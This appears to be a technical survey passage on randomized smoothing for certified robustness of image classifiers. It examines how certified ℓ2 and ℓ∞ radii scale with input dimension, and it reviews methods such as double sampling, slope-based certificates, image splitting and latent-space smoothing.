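Averaging works because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat the same information. More generally, suppose two images from different classes are a distance D apart, as in the previous section's example. Given a single noisy copy of one of them, no base model can identify which image it came from with accuracy above Φ(D/(2σ)). So σ can grow with √d at constant accuracy only if the distance between the classes also grows with √d.

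Enlarging a picture raises the σ that a classifier can tolerate, but widening its field of view does not. Suppose two classes differ only in a small mark that covers 16 colour values and changes each by 0.5. The distance between them is 0.5 × √16 = 2, whatever the size of the picture around the mark. The best possible accuracy in telling them apart is 97.7% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 2.0. A camera that takes in a wider scene without showing the mark in more detail therefore increases d but not the tolerable σ. The same applies to a longer recording that contains the same short sound.

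The argument also fails for inputs whose coordinates measure different things, such as the network-traffic features discussed earlier, because the average of a port number and a packet count is meaningless. If we add columns that have no bearing on the class, f can ignore them, so p_A and the ℓ2 radius stay the same. But a real network still has to learn which noisy columns to ignore from its training examples.

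Even for images, averaging can remove information needed for classification. For example, it turns black and white stripes one pixel wide into plain grey. The classifier for small images then can't recognise the stripes, although a different base model could still recognise them under noise if they cover enough pixels.

### How much more noise do larger images tolerate?

A 224 by 224 image is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, so if ImageNet photographs were simply enlarged CIFAR-10 images, a classifier could keep its CIFAR-10 accuracy with seven times the noise. The 2019 networks of Cohen and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 66% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, so they would reach 66% on the enlarged images at σ = 3.5. On ImageNet, however, accuracy had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.0.

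This comparison changes the classification task and the network as well as the dimension. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of which differ only in detail, while CIFAR-10 has ten. At the same noise scale, ImageNet does better at large radii. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 was 26% on ImageNet and 14% on CIFAR-10. With the newer diffusion denoiser, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 18 points on ImageNet and by 26 on CIFAR-10. Larger images seem to tolerate noise better, but by much less than a factor of seven.

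*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states that the certified ℓ2 radius does not increase on large datasets even though the input dimension d does. This is nearly true for a typical image. In the 2019 results, the largest radius certified for about half of the test images with a single noise scale was roughly 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each color value by 1.8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet.

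### From the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ∞ norm

Many attacks may change every pixel by a small amount, so researchers often want a certificate in the ℓ∞ norm. It belongs to a family of norms, one for each number p ≥ 1. The ℓp norm of δ is

(|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The ℓp norm is the Euclidean length when p = 2. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and the norm approaches the ℓ∞ norm.

An ℓ2 certificate gives a certificate in any other ℓp norm if we know how long a perturbation with a given ℓp norm can be. For p above 2, the longest ones change every coordinate by the same amount t. Their ℓ2 norm is t√d and their ℓp norm is t·d^(1/p), so the ratio is d^(1/2 − 1/p). Dividing the certified ℓ2 radius by this ratio gives a valid ℓp radius:

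R_p = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by √d. An ℓ2 radius of 1 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.66/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image, which is less than one brightness level. For the ℓ4 norm, the divisor is the fourth root of d, and the corresponding radii are 0.134 and 0.051. For p below 2, the radius does not shrink, because the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓp norm.

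The next table gives the smallest σ that could certify a desired ℓ∞ radius, assuming 100,000 unanimous votes.

| Change allowed in every value | ℓ2 radius needed, CIFAR-10 | Smallest σ, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 radius needed, ImageNet | Smallest σ, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 3.04 | 0.80 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 6.09 | 1.60 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 12.2 | 3.19 |

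Changes of 8/255 and 16/255 to each pixel value are standard test cases in computer vision. On ImageNet, certifying 8/255 requires noise with a standard deviation (σ) more than three times the range from black to white, or 5.2 times that range if only 99% of the noisy copies agree. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results is 3.0, which corresponds to a change of just under 2/255 to each pixel value. At that radius, the σ = 1.0 model had a certified accuracy of 12%.

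Averaging an ImageNet picture down to 32 by 32 pixels reduces noise with σ = 3.2 to σ = 0.46, the value in the table for CIFAR-10. The noise needed to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 grows with √d, and so does the noise that redundant images can tolerate. Certifying that radius is therefore no harder at the higher resolution if 32 by 32 pixels are enough to recognise the class. It is already hard on CIFAR-10, though, where the 2019 networks reached at most 14% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which is smaller than the 1.74 needed.

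The guarantee for feature extractors weakens by the same factor. At σ = 0.5, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level moves the averaged feature vector by at most 0.35. For a 224 by 224 image, the Lipschitz bound for the same change is 2.4, which is useless because the vector can never move more than 2. A tighter formula, based on the overlap of the two noise distributions, gives 1.74, which still allows the vector to point in almost any direction.

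### Why the certificate cannot recover the factor of √d

For some classifiers, dividing by √d greatly underestimates robustness. Suppose a linear ImageNet classifier uses only one colour value, which is 0.5 away from the threshold. No change below 0.5, or 127 brightness levels, can alter the answer, but the converted certificate covers only changes of up to 0.33 levels.

Now suppose f depends on the average of all the colour values instead, and x is again at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the boundary. Changing every value by slightly more than 0.33 levels in the right direction changes the answer, so the converted radius is exact. Both classifiers have the same p_A under Gaussian noise, so a certificate based only on p_A must assign them the same radius, which has to be the smaller of their two true radii.

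This leaves open whether a different kind of noise could do better. Gaussian noise suits an ℓ2 ball because both are the same in every direction. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other ℓp norms just as well.

### Noise that is independent in each coordinate

Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a large class of distributions that add independent noise to each coordinate, the largest certifiable ℓp radius for p above 2 falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the input dimension. Converting the Gaussian ℓ2 certificate to ℓp gives the same rate, so no distribution in this class can improve on it.

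The classifier that looks at the average shows why. Suppose each coordinate gets independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. The average of the noise over all coordinates then has a standard deviation of only σ/√d. Let f return class A if the average of the noisy input exceeds the average of x by no more than s, and choose s so that A gets a share p_A of the votes. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known standard deviation, gives

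s ≤ (σ/√d) √(p_A/(1 − p_A)).

An attacker who adds slightly more than s to every coordinate shifts the average by the same amount, and A loses its majority. The ℓp norm of this perturbation is about s·d^(1/p). No certificate based on p_A alone can therefore exceed

σ √(p_A/(1 − p_A)) / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

At p_A = 0.99, the square root is 9.9, while the corresponding factor in the Gaussian formula is Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. Other noise with the same standard deviation could therefore enlarge the radius at most about fourfold. A gain that large is unlikely in high dimensions. If the noise distribution in each coordinate stays fixed as d grows, the central limit theorem makes the average almost normal, and the factor falls to about 2.33.

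Some noise distributions give much weaker guarantees than Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, and f returns class A exactly when every coordinate of the noisy input is within 1 of its value in x. All the votes at x go to A. If an attacker adds t to every coordinate, each one stays within that range with probability 1 − t/2, so A's share of the votes falls to (1 − t/2)^d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, A loses its majority when t reaches about 0.000009, or 0.002 brightness levels. Kumar and colleagues prove that for uniform noise in a cube, the ℓp radius falls as 1/d^(1 − 1/p). For the ℓ∞ norm this is 1/d, compared with 1/√d for Gaussian noise.

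The ℓ∞ radius still falls as 1/√d with Cauchy noise. The Chebyshev argument doesn't apply here because the tails are too heavy for the noise to have a finite standard deviation. The average of many Cauchy values is as widely spread as a single one, but a base model can use the median of z − x instead. For noise of scale γ, the median has a spread of about 1.57γ/√d, and adding t to every coordinate shifts it by t, so the shift needed to change the prediction falls as 1/√d.

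### Noise of any kind

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independent coordinates and ask how strong any noise must be to protect every possible base model. Protection here means that whenever the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than a margin m of the votes, no perturbation with an ℓp norm of at most r changes the prediction.

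Such noise must have nearly the same distribution before and after the shift. If the shift lowered some event's probability by more than m, a base model could vote according to whether that event occurred. Its leading class would then be ahead by more than m at x and could lose its lead at x + δ. The total variation distance, which is the largest change the shift makes to any event's probability, can therefore be at most m.

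If the noise has little spread along a perturbation δ compared with the ℓ2 norm of δ, a sample's position in that direction shows whether δ has been added. The spread along δ must therefore be comparable to that norm. Among perturbations with an ℓp norm of r, the largest ℓ2 norm is r·d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d^(1/2 − 1/p) is the factor from the norm conversion.

One such direction would not rule out useful noise, which could be strong in that direction and weak in all others. But the set of allowed perturbations has many corners. In two dimensions with the ℓ∞ norm, (r, r) and (r, −r) are both as long as possible and at right angles to each other. In four dimensions there are four such corners. Blum and colleagues prove that in d dimensions at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions are long enough, and the noise needs a large spread in each of them. Adding up the squares by Pythagoras' theorem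 gives

E‖ε‖² ≥ (r² d^(2 − 2/p)/800) × (1 − m)/m².

This total could still be concentrated in a few coordinates. To rule that out, Blum and colleagues remove the coordinate with the largest variance, apply the same argument to the rest, and repeat. They conclude that at least 99% of the coordinates need variance that grows as d^(1 − 2/p). For the ℓ∞ norm, this means the variance grows in proportion to d and the standard deviation grows in proportion to √d. Gaussian smoothing, with its ℓ2 radius divided by √d, already achieves this rate, so they call it almost optimal.

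The theorem establishes a rate of growth, but its constant is too small to settle what is possible for today's images. For a 224 by 224 colour image with r = 8/255 and m = 0.5 (a 75% vote if there are two classes), the bound requires root-mean-square noise of at least 0.61 per colour value, which existing classifiers can handle. Gaussian noise would need σ = 18 to give the same guarantee. The bound reaches 3 per value only for colour images about 1,100 pixels wide and high.

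The ℓ∞ guarantee requires noise that grows as √d. If the distance between classes grows more slowly than that, as for the small mark in a wider scene, the noise eventually dominates the useful information. Blum and colleagues conclude that this will happen for high-dimensional images because pixel values have a fixed range, but it doesn't follow from the fixed range alone. A base model that averages blocks of an enlarged picture can cope with noise that grows as √d.

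*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* lists the two results above alongside versions of this barrier published in 2020 by Hayes and by Yang and colleagues. Like the limit on the ℓ2 radius, these barriers apply only to certificates that use no information about f except its vote shares.

### Does the ℓ2 radius also fall as 1/√d?

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extend the negative results to the ℓ2 norm. Their bound covers all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin, meaning that ε and −ε are equally likely. For noise with density q it is

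R < (5/√d) Ψ⁻¹(p_A/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷); q),

where Ψ(r; q) is the probability that the noise vector is shorter than r. Its inverse Ψ⁻¹ is therefore the length that the noise stays below with the stated probability.

The 5 and the √d both come from a short argument. In high dimension, a vector in a random direction has only a small component along any fixed direction. The probability that this component exceeds 5/√d times the vector's length is below 5×10⁻⁷. Let ρ be the value of Ψ⁻¹ in the bound, and let f return class A when the noisy input's displacement from the original input is shorter than ρ and has a component below 5ρ/√d along a chosen direction u. For a suitable u, the second condition rarely fails, so A gets at least a share p_A of the votes. Now shift the input by slightly more than 5ρ/√d along u. The total displacement can then meet the second condition only if the noise has a negative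 component along u, which by symmetry happens at most half the time. Class A loses its majority, so the certified radius can't exceed 5ρ/√d.

For Gaussian noise, the factor 1/√d in the formula cancels because the length of the noise vector is close to σ√d. This leaves a bound of about 5σ. The table uses p_A = 0.999 and compares the bound with the exact Gaussian radius, 3.09σ, for two choices of σ.

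| d | Bound, σ = 0.5 | Exact radius, σ = 0.5 | Bound, σ = 1/√d | Exact radius, σ = 1/√d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 784 (MNIST) | 2.70 | 1.55 | 0.193 | 0.110 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 2.60 | 1.55 | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 2.51 | 1.55 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

At a fixed σ, the bound levels off at 2.5 as d grows, and the exact radius doesn't change. Both fall as 1/√d in the last two columns, but only because σ does. With σ = 1/√d, the noise vector has a length of about 1 whatever d is. On ImageNet, this σ is 0.66 brightness levels, about 190 times smaller than σ = 0.5.

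For Gaussian noise, the bound also adds nothing to Cohen and colleagues' result. The bound applies only when p_A is below 1 − 5×10⁻⁷, and the exact radius is then always below 4.9σ. At p_A = 0.9, the exact radius is 1.28σ, about a quarter of the bound.

The published abstract states only that the upper bounds have a constant multiplier of order 1/√d. The summary on the paper's conference poster makes the stronger claim that the radius itself scales as O(1/√d), next to a plot that sets σ = 1/√d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeats this stronger claim to motivate its own method, and its plot of the bound also uses σ = 1/√d. That method, dual smoothing, splits an image into two smaller ones and is unrelated to the method of the same name that chooses σ for each input.

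The 1/√d decline would occur if a base model could tolerate only a fixed total length of noise. A model that copes with a length of 27.7, as on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, would then need σ = 0.07 on ImageNet, and its ℓ2 radius could not exceed about 0.36. But networks trained on noisy images can tolerate longer noise in higher dimensions. The ImageNet networks of 2019 had a clean accuracy of 57% with noise of length 194. Wu and colleagues themselves argue that training with noise can alleviate some of the limitations in practice. It lets the model use longer noise vectors, which increases the factor that multiplies 1/√d in their formula.

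They also report that the gap between certified radii and their upper bounds is small on real data. One of their two bounds replaces Ψ⁻¹ with a radius that depends on the input as well as the noise, and they evaluated it on 100 random CIFAR-10 images. A small gap at a fixed dimension leaves little room for other certificates based on the same vote shares to do better. Evidence of a decline with d would require a comparison across dimensions.

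For noise that looks the same in every direction and perturbations measured in an ℓp norm with p above 2, Wu and colleagues prove a bound with 5/d^(1 − 1/p) in place of 5/√d. With Gaussian noise, the bound becomes about 5σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which shrinks as the dimension d grows, at the same rate that Kumar and colleagues found for independent noise.

A fixed noise scale also gives a stable ℓ2 radius for another noise family. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives a formula for the certified radius under noise whose density falls off with a different power of the distance from the centre than the Gaussian's. As d grows, this radius converges to the one given by Cohen and colleagues' formula. This is expected for any noise that has no preferred direction and a length close to σ√d, because in high dimension its component along a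 single direction is almost exactly normal with standard deviation σ, and the worst-case half-space depends only on that component.

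## What can enlarge the certified radius in high dimensions?

The certified radius can be much smaller than the distance over which the smoothed model g keeps its answer. Suppose f returns the correct class everywhere within distance 10 of a CIFAR-10 image x and a wrong class everywhere else, and let σ = 0.09. The noise then has a length of about 5, and in high dimension it is almost exactly perpendicular to any fixed perturbation δ. By Pythagoras, a noisy copy of x + δ lies about √(‖δ‖² + 25) from x. This is less than 10 when ‖δ‖ is below about 8.7, so g is correct up to that distance. But with 100,000 noisy copies, the standard procedure can't certify a radius above 3.81σ, or 0.34.

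The radius is so small because a linear classifier whose boundary lies 0.34 from x would also win all 100,000 votes in about one run in a thousand. Knowing p_A exactly would increase the radius to 6.4, because the true share of wrong votes is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and a linear classifier with that share would have its boundary 6.4 from x. But nobody could establish so small a share by sampling, and 6.4 is still less than 8.7.

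A larger certificate therefore requires other information about f. Researchers have tried to get it by measuring f in more ways around x, or by designing the system so that it adds noise in a smaller or better-understood space.

### A second noise distribution

Stronger noise would separate the two classifiers in the example. At a noise scale of 0.15, the noise has a length of about 8.3, so f would still get every vote right, while the linear classifier would get 1.1% of them wrong. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* turns this idea into a certificate by measuring f's votes under two noise distributions:

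1. Run f on 50,000 copies of x with the smoothing noise and on 50,000 copies with a second kind of noise. Compute a confidence interval for class A's share of each vote.
2. Choose a trial radius r. Among all base models that fit both intervals, find the one least likely to return A after a perturbation of length r.
3. If even that model returns A more than half the time, r is a valid radius. Search for the largest r that passes.

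The second step extends the half-space argument. Let p and q be the densities of the two noise distributions, and let z be the displacement from x. The worst base model returns A where

p(z − δ) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z),

and the program searches for the numbers λ₁ and λ₂ that reproduce the two vote shares. With Gaussian noise and λ₂ = 0, this region is the half-space again.

The method also multiplies the density of the Gaussian smoothing noise by ‖ε‖^(−2k), which favours short vectors. It then rescales the noise to keep the same root-mean-square length. Gaussian noise on a 224 by 224 colour image practically always has a length within 1% of σ√d. With the paper's ImageNet setting, k = d/2 − 4, the middle 80% of the new noise's lengths range from 0.66 to 1.29 times σ√d.

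The certified radius grows in proportion to √d if the base model f returns the correct class almost everywhere within a distance T of x, where T is the length that a fixed share of Gaussian noise vectors stay below. In high dimension, T is close to σ√d. For large enough d, the theorem then guarantees a radius of at least 0.02σ√d. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ, which doesn't shrink as d grows.

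Counting the copies that land inside this ball shows where the √d comes from. With k = d/2 − 4, about 57% of the noise vectors are shorter than σ√d. A perturbation adds about ‖δ‖² to each copy's squared distance from x, so more than half of the copies stay in the ball until ‖δ‖ reaches about 0.29σ√d. The theorem's constant is smaller because the theorem covers a range of values of k and its proof is conservative. On CIFAR-10 the theorem guarantees a radius of only 1.1σ, less than the standard procedure can certify, but on ImageNet it guarantees 7.8σ.

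However, the growth with √d depends on f being right on practically all of the ball, which sampling can't prove. After 50,000 unanimous votes, f could still be wrong on 0.015% of the copies, and those copies could all lie in the direction of the attack. In the paper's simulations, sampling error quickly suppressed the growth.

The table gives the measured gains in certified accuracy, in per cent, for networks trained on noisy images. The standard certificate uses 100,000 copies with the same smoothing noise.

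| Dataset | Certificate | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Standard | 96.9 | 88.4 | 25.5 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | Double sampling | 97.0 | 89.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 41.3 | 18.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Double sampling | 42.7 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 47.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet | Double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |

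These gains don't make up for the certified accuracy lost by changing the noise. With ordinary Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues reached certified accuracies of 49%, 37%, 19% and 12% on ImageNet at the same four radii. According to the paper, ordinary noise with the best training methods does as well as double sampling or slightly better. The paper suggests that training methods designed for double sampling could make it do better, since existing ones aim to enlarge the standard certificate.

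Double sampling extends to feature vectors because its proof allows f to return any number between 0 and 1. For two prototypes of equal length, we can use the score (1 + u·f)/2 from the second section, where u points from the rival prototype towards the nearest one. But the condition for growth with √d requires a score of 1 throughout the ball, so every feature vector there would have to point exactly along u. Real feature vectors scatter, so any gain would probably be small.

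### Mapping the region around an input

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the limits come from current certificates, not from smoothing itself. They separate the noise that defines the smoothed classifier g from the noise used to learn about the base classifier f. The second kind is used only during certification, so adding more of it doesn't change g or its clean accuracy.

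Their first theorem measures how far the standard certificate can fall short. They use noise spread uniformly over a ball of radius r, and a base model f that is wrong only inside a cone with its tip at x. As the cone narrows, the gap between the smoothed model g's true vote after an attack and the vote the certificate guarantees grows. In the extreme case, f is right almost everywhere, so g's true vote is always 100%. But the certificate must hold even if f is wrong everywhere outside the noise ball around x, so it guarantees only the share of that ball that overlaps with the shifted ball.

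With r = 1 and a perturbation of length 0.1, this share is about 61% in 100 dimensions and 0.6% in 3,072. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that it tends to zero as d grows with r fixed. Fixing r makes the noise in each coordinate shrink as 1/√d. If r instead grows with √d, the share stays the same.

They also looked for such gaps in CIFAR-10 networks. Where the standard certificate is exact, making the noise ball slightly larger must lower the vote for the correct class. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the vote rose instead. This suggests that many certificates are too small, but doesn't show by how much. The count includes even the slightest increases, many of which sampling error alone could produce.

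Ettedgui and colleagues' second theorem is that finitely many noise distributions are enough to get as close as we like to g's true guarantee, as long as the decision boundary is continuous. To prove it, they divide the space around x into small cubes and run f with uniform noise in each one to find the cubes that lie entirely inside the correct region. Smaller cubes describe that region more accurately.

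The number of cubes grows exponentially with d. Cutting the range of each CIFAR-10 colour value into two parts gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cubes. Finding the worst base model that fits all the measurements adds more computation, because it requires one weight per noise distribution. If the extra noise is Gaussian, the program can estimate the necessary probabilities by sampling in two dimensions, the position along the attack and the distance from that line. Fitting the weights is still hard, and the paper doesn't implement the certificates.

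Changing the noise distribution would not solve the opening example if the noise still looks the same in every direction. Suppose we change f so that it is also wrong at every point whose displacement from x in one direction u exceeds 0.69. Noise of length 10 has a standard deviation of only 0.18 in that direction, so at most 0.007% of the noisy copies would reveal the change. Longer noise would land outside the ball, where f is already wrong. With 100,000 copies of any lengths, a program would miss the change at least once in a thousand runs. At the usual error rate, it therefore can't certify a radius above 0.69, even though the original g is correct up to 8.7.

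Knowing the shape of the decision region removes this obstacle. If we knew that f's correct region was a ball centred at x, we could find its radius by increasing the length of the noise until the votes changed, and then calculate the distance of 8.7. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that two noise distributions are enough if the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at x. For an ordinary neural network, nobody knows the shape in advance. The same approach works for scores derived from feature vectors, with the same drawbacks.

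### Using the slope of the vote

The certificate can also use the slope of class A's vote share near x. As the first section showed, a half-space has the steepest possible slope for a given p_A. If the measured slope is smaller, f can't be a half-space, and the certified radius can grow.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, found the new worst case. It is a slab between two flat boundaries, one w₁σ ahead of x in the direction of the attack and the other w₂σ behind it. If φ is the standard normal density, the two distances follow from

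Φ(w₁) − Φ(−w₂) = p_A and φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ × slope.

The certified radius is the shift at which the slab's share of the votes falls to one half. The table gives the largest possible gain, which occurs when the slope is zero and x is in the middle of the slab.

| p_A | Radius from p_A alone | Radius if the slope is zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 90% | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 99% | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |
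| 99.9% | 3.09σ | 3.29σ |

The gain is small for confident votes because the slope can be zero even when the errors lie in just two groups on opposite sides of x, whose effects on the slope cancel. The nearer boundary then accounts for half of the wrong votes instead of all of them, which moves it only slightly further away. In the opening example, knowing that the slope is zero would raise the radius from 0.34 to 0.36. Levine and colleagues prove that their formula is the best possible for these two measurements, so a better proof can't improve it.

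Measuring the slope also takes many noisy copies of the input in high dimension, because the number required grows in proportion to d. The estimator takes pairs of copies, multiplies the two noise vectors together if f returns A on both, and averages the results. On CIFAR-10 with 100,000 copies, its error margin is about 2.6σ², while the quantity it estimates can't exceed 0.16σ². Even on handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, the radii didn't increase significantly until the experiments used 10 million copies.

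Levine and colleagues therefore propose a method that needs less computation, called dipole smoothing, which runs f on both x + ε and x − ε for each noise vector ε. This can enlarge the radius because a perturbation can't move towards two opposite errors at once. If p_A is 90% and all the errors come in opposite pairs, the radius is 1.64σ, but if none do, it stays at 1.28σ. The amount of computation doesn't depend directly on d. The gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were modest and went mainly to images with small radii. Some large radii shrank slightly because the method has to estimate two quantities from the same number of runs.

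The slope is more useful against attacks that can change the input only in some directions. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues independently derived the same ℓ2 certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, and also calculated how far x can safely move in each direction. The safe distance is shortest in the direction where the vote falls fastest. If the slope is as steep as possible, f must be a half-space, and a perturbation at an angle θ to that direction can be 1/cos θ times as long. If that slope were spread equally over the three colours of an image, the radius would be 1.73 times as large for an attack that changes only the red values.

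This explains the experimental results. With 200,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, the ordinary ℓ2 radii improved only marginally. Certified accuracy rose substantially for attacks on the red channel and for attacks measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Uniform noise still gave better ℓ1 results, though it is a poor choice for ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞ results improved slightly on CIFAR-10 with 4 million copies.

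Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed model at x together determine the model everywhere. If we knew them perfectly, we could calculate the exact region in which class A keeps a majority. The impossibility results therefore don't apply to certificates that use derivatives. But a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million different second derivatives and 4.8 billion third derivatives, and the method would have to estimate them from noisy votes.

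The slope certificate requires only that f lies between 0 and 1, so it also applies to the feature-vector score. Its relative gain can be largest for inputs close to a boundary between prototypes, if their score changes slowly there.

### Splitting an image into two

The other approach adds noise in a lower-dimensional space. Xia and colleagues (2024) split each image into two smaller ones with m and n colour values, where m + n = d. From each block of 2 by 2 pixels, the first sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal, and the second takes the other two. Each sub-image has its own classifier and its own noise of scale σ, and the system adds the two vote shares for each class.

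If class A gets shares p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

To change the result, an attacker has to change the two sub-images by lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The whole perturbation is shortest when both changes have the same length, so the certified radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))/√2. When the vote shares p₁ and p₂ both equal p, the radius is √2σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 41% more than ordinary smoothing certifies with the same σ and vote share.

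Xia and colleagues compare their method with the upper bound from the previous section, 5/√d times a typical noise length. For the split image, the corresponding bound is

(5/√(2m)) × ℓ₁ + (5/√(2n)) × ℓ₂,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are typical noise lengths for the two sub-images. With Gaussian noise, these are close to σ√m and σ√n, so the bound is about 7.1σ, compared with 5σ for ordinary smoothing. Splitting the image equally therefore improves the bound by a factor of √2 in any dimension.

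Even this factor depends on each half being as easy to classify as the whole. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance D apart, with the difference spread evenly over both halves. The sub-images are D/√2 apart, so the best possible Φ⁻¹(p) falls by a factor of √2. This cancels the gain, so both methods certify a radius of D/2. If the whole difference lies in one half, splitting certifies only 0.35D. Splitting can also remove a pattern entirely, as a chequerboard of single pixels would become one plain white sub-image and one plain black one.

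In practice, networks don't reach the best possible accuracy, so splitting can still help. The table gives the results, in per cent, for networks trained on noisy images. Each figure is the better of the results for the two noise scales in its row.

| Dataset | Method | σ | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.25, 0.50 | 76.2 | 42.4 | 22.2 | 9.9 |
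| CIFAR-10 | Split | 0.18, 0.36 | 83.4 | 50.2 | 24.7 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Split | 0.25, 0.50 | 78.1 | 48.7 | 24.5 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.25, 0.50 | 67.0 | 48.4 | 38.0 | 28.4 |
| ImageNet | Split | 0.18, 0.36 | 70.6 | 52.0 | 38.4 | 25.4 |
| ImageNet | Split | 0.25, 0.50 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 35.6 | 29.8 |

Splitting raised clean accuracy by seven points on CIFAR-10 and by almost four on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from combining two networks, since ensembles also improve ordinary smoothing. The split system also uses more computation, because it runs a network on noisy copies of both sub-images after enlarging them to the original size.

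The paper's largest gains, which use a diffusion denoiser, don't follow from its theorem. Xia and colleagues put the two noisy sub-images back together before denoising in those experiments, because the denoiser works better on the whole image. A change to one half can then affect both votes, so the attacker no longer has to divide the perturbation between them. The valid radius is the reported radius divided by √2. On CIFAR-10, the reported certified accuracy of 42.1% at a radius of 1.0 therefore applies at 0.71, while ordinary smoothing with the same denoiser had 44.3% at 0.75.

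Splitting also works for feature extractors. If each sub-image has its own extractor with outputs of length at most one, the average of the two smoothed feature vectors has Lipschitz constant 0.56/σ instead of 0.80/σ. But both extractors are new, so components built for the original one may not work with their features.

### Adding noise after an encoder

We can also split the network into an encoder and a second part. The encoder runs once on the clean input, and we add noise to its output, so only the second part has to run thousands of times. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the second part and certifies a radius R_z for changes in the encoder's features.

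An attacker changes the input, though, and a small change to it can move the features a long way. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, a certified radius of R_z in feature space gives a certified radius of R_z/L for the input. A feature radius of 0.5 gives an input radius of 0.5 if L = 1, but only 0.01 if L = 50. If L is unknown, as with an ordinary encoder such as CLIP, there is no certificate for the input.

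*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) avoids this problem by building an encoder whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, as in the Lipschitz-bounded networks discussed earlier. Its convolutions are orthogonal, and its nonlinear step sorts small groups of values, which can't increase the distance between two inputs. Many networks add a layer's input to its output, which could double the constant, so the encoder takes a weighted average of the two instead. The paper's theorem mistakenly places the Lipschitz condition on the second part of the network, but the proof correctly applies it to the encoder.

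The main benefit was speed. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with half of the layers in the encoder, the time per image fell from 11.2 to 7.9 seconds. Clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 77.6%, and the average certified radius from 0.47 to 0.44. A deeper encoder cut the time to 6.1 seconds but lowered the average radius to 0.39. Zeng and colleagues attribute the losses to orthogonal layers being hard to train and limited in flexibility.

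On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the time fell from 100 to 48 seconds and the average radius fell from 0.65 to 0.53. The accuracies in this experiment are hard to explain. For ordinary smoothing at σ = 1.0, the paper reports 69%, 25 points above the network of Cohen and colleagues.

The method doesn't need a low-dimensional feature space. On CIFAR-10, the encoder turned 3,072 colour values into 32,768 features, by the paper's count. The encoder helps because it processes the clean input and can use fine detail before noise obscures it.

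In the opening example, the right encoder would close almost the whole gap. Suppose it maps each input to 10 minus the input's distance from x. This number is positive exactly where f is correct, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. If we add noise with σ = 3 to the encoder's output at x and vote on the sign, the correct class gets 99.96% of the votes. The exact certified radius is 10, and 100,000 noisy copies would typically certify about 9.6. This works only because we know the shape of the correct region and can build a function that measures the distance to its edge.

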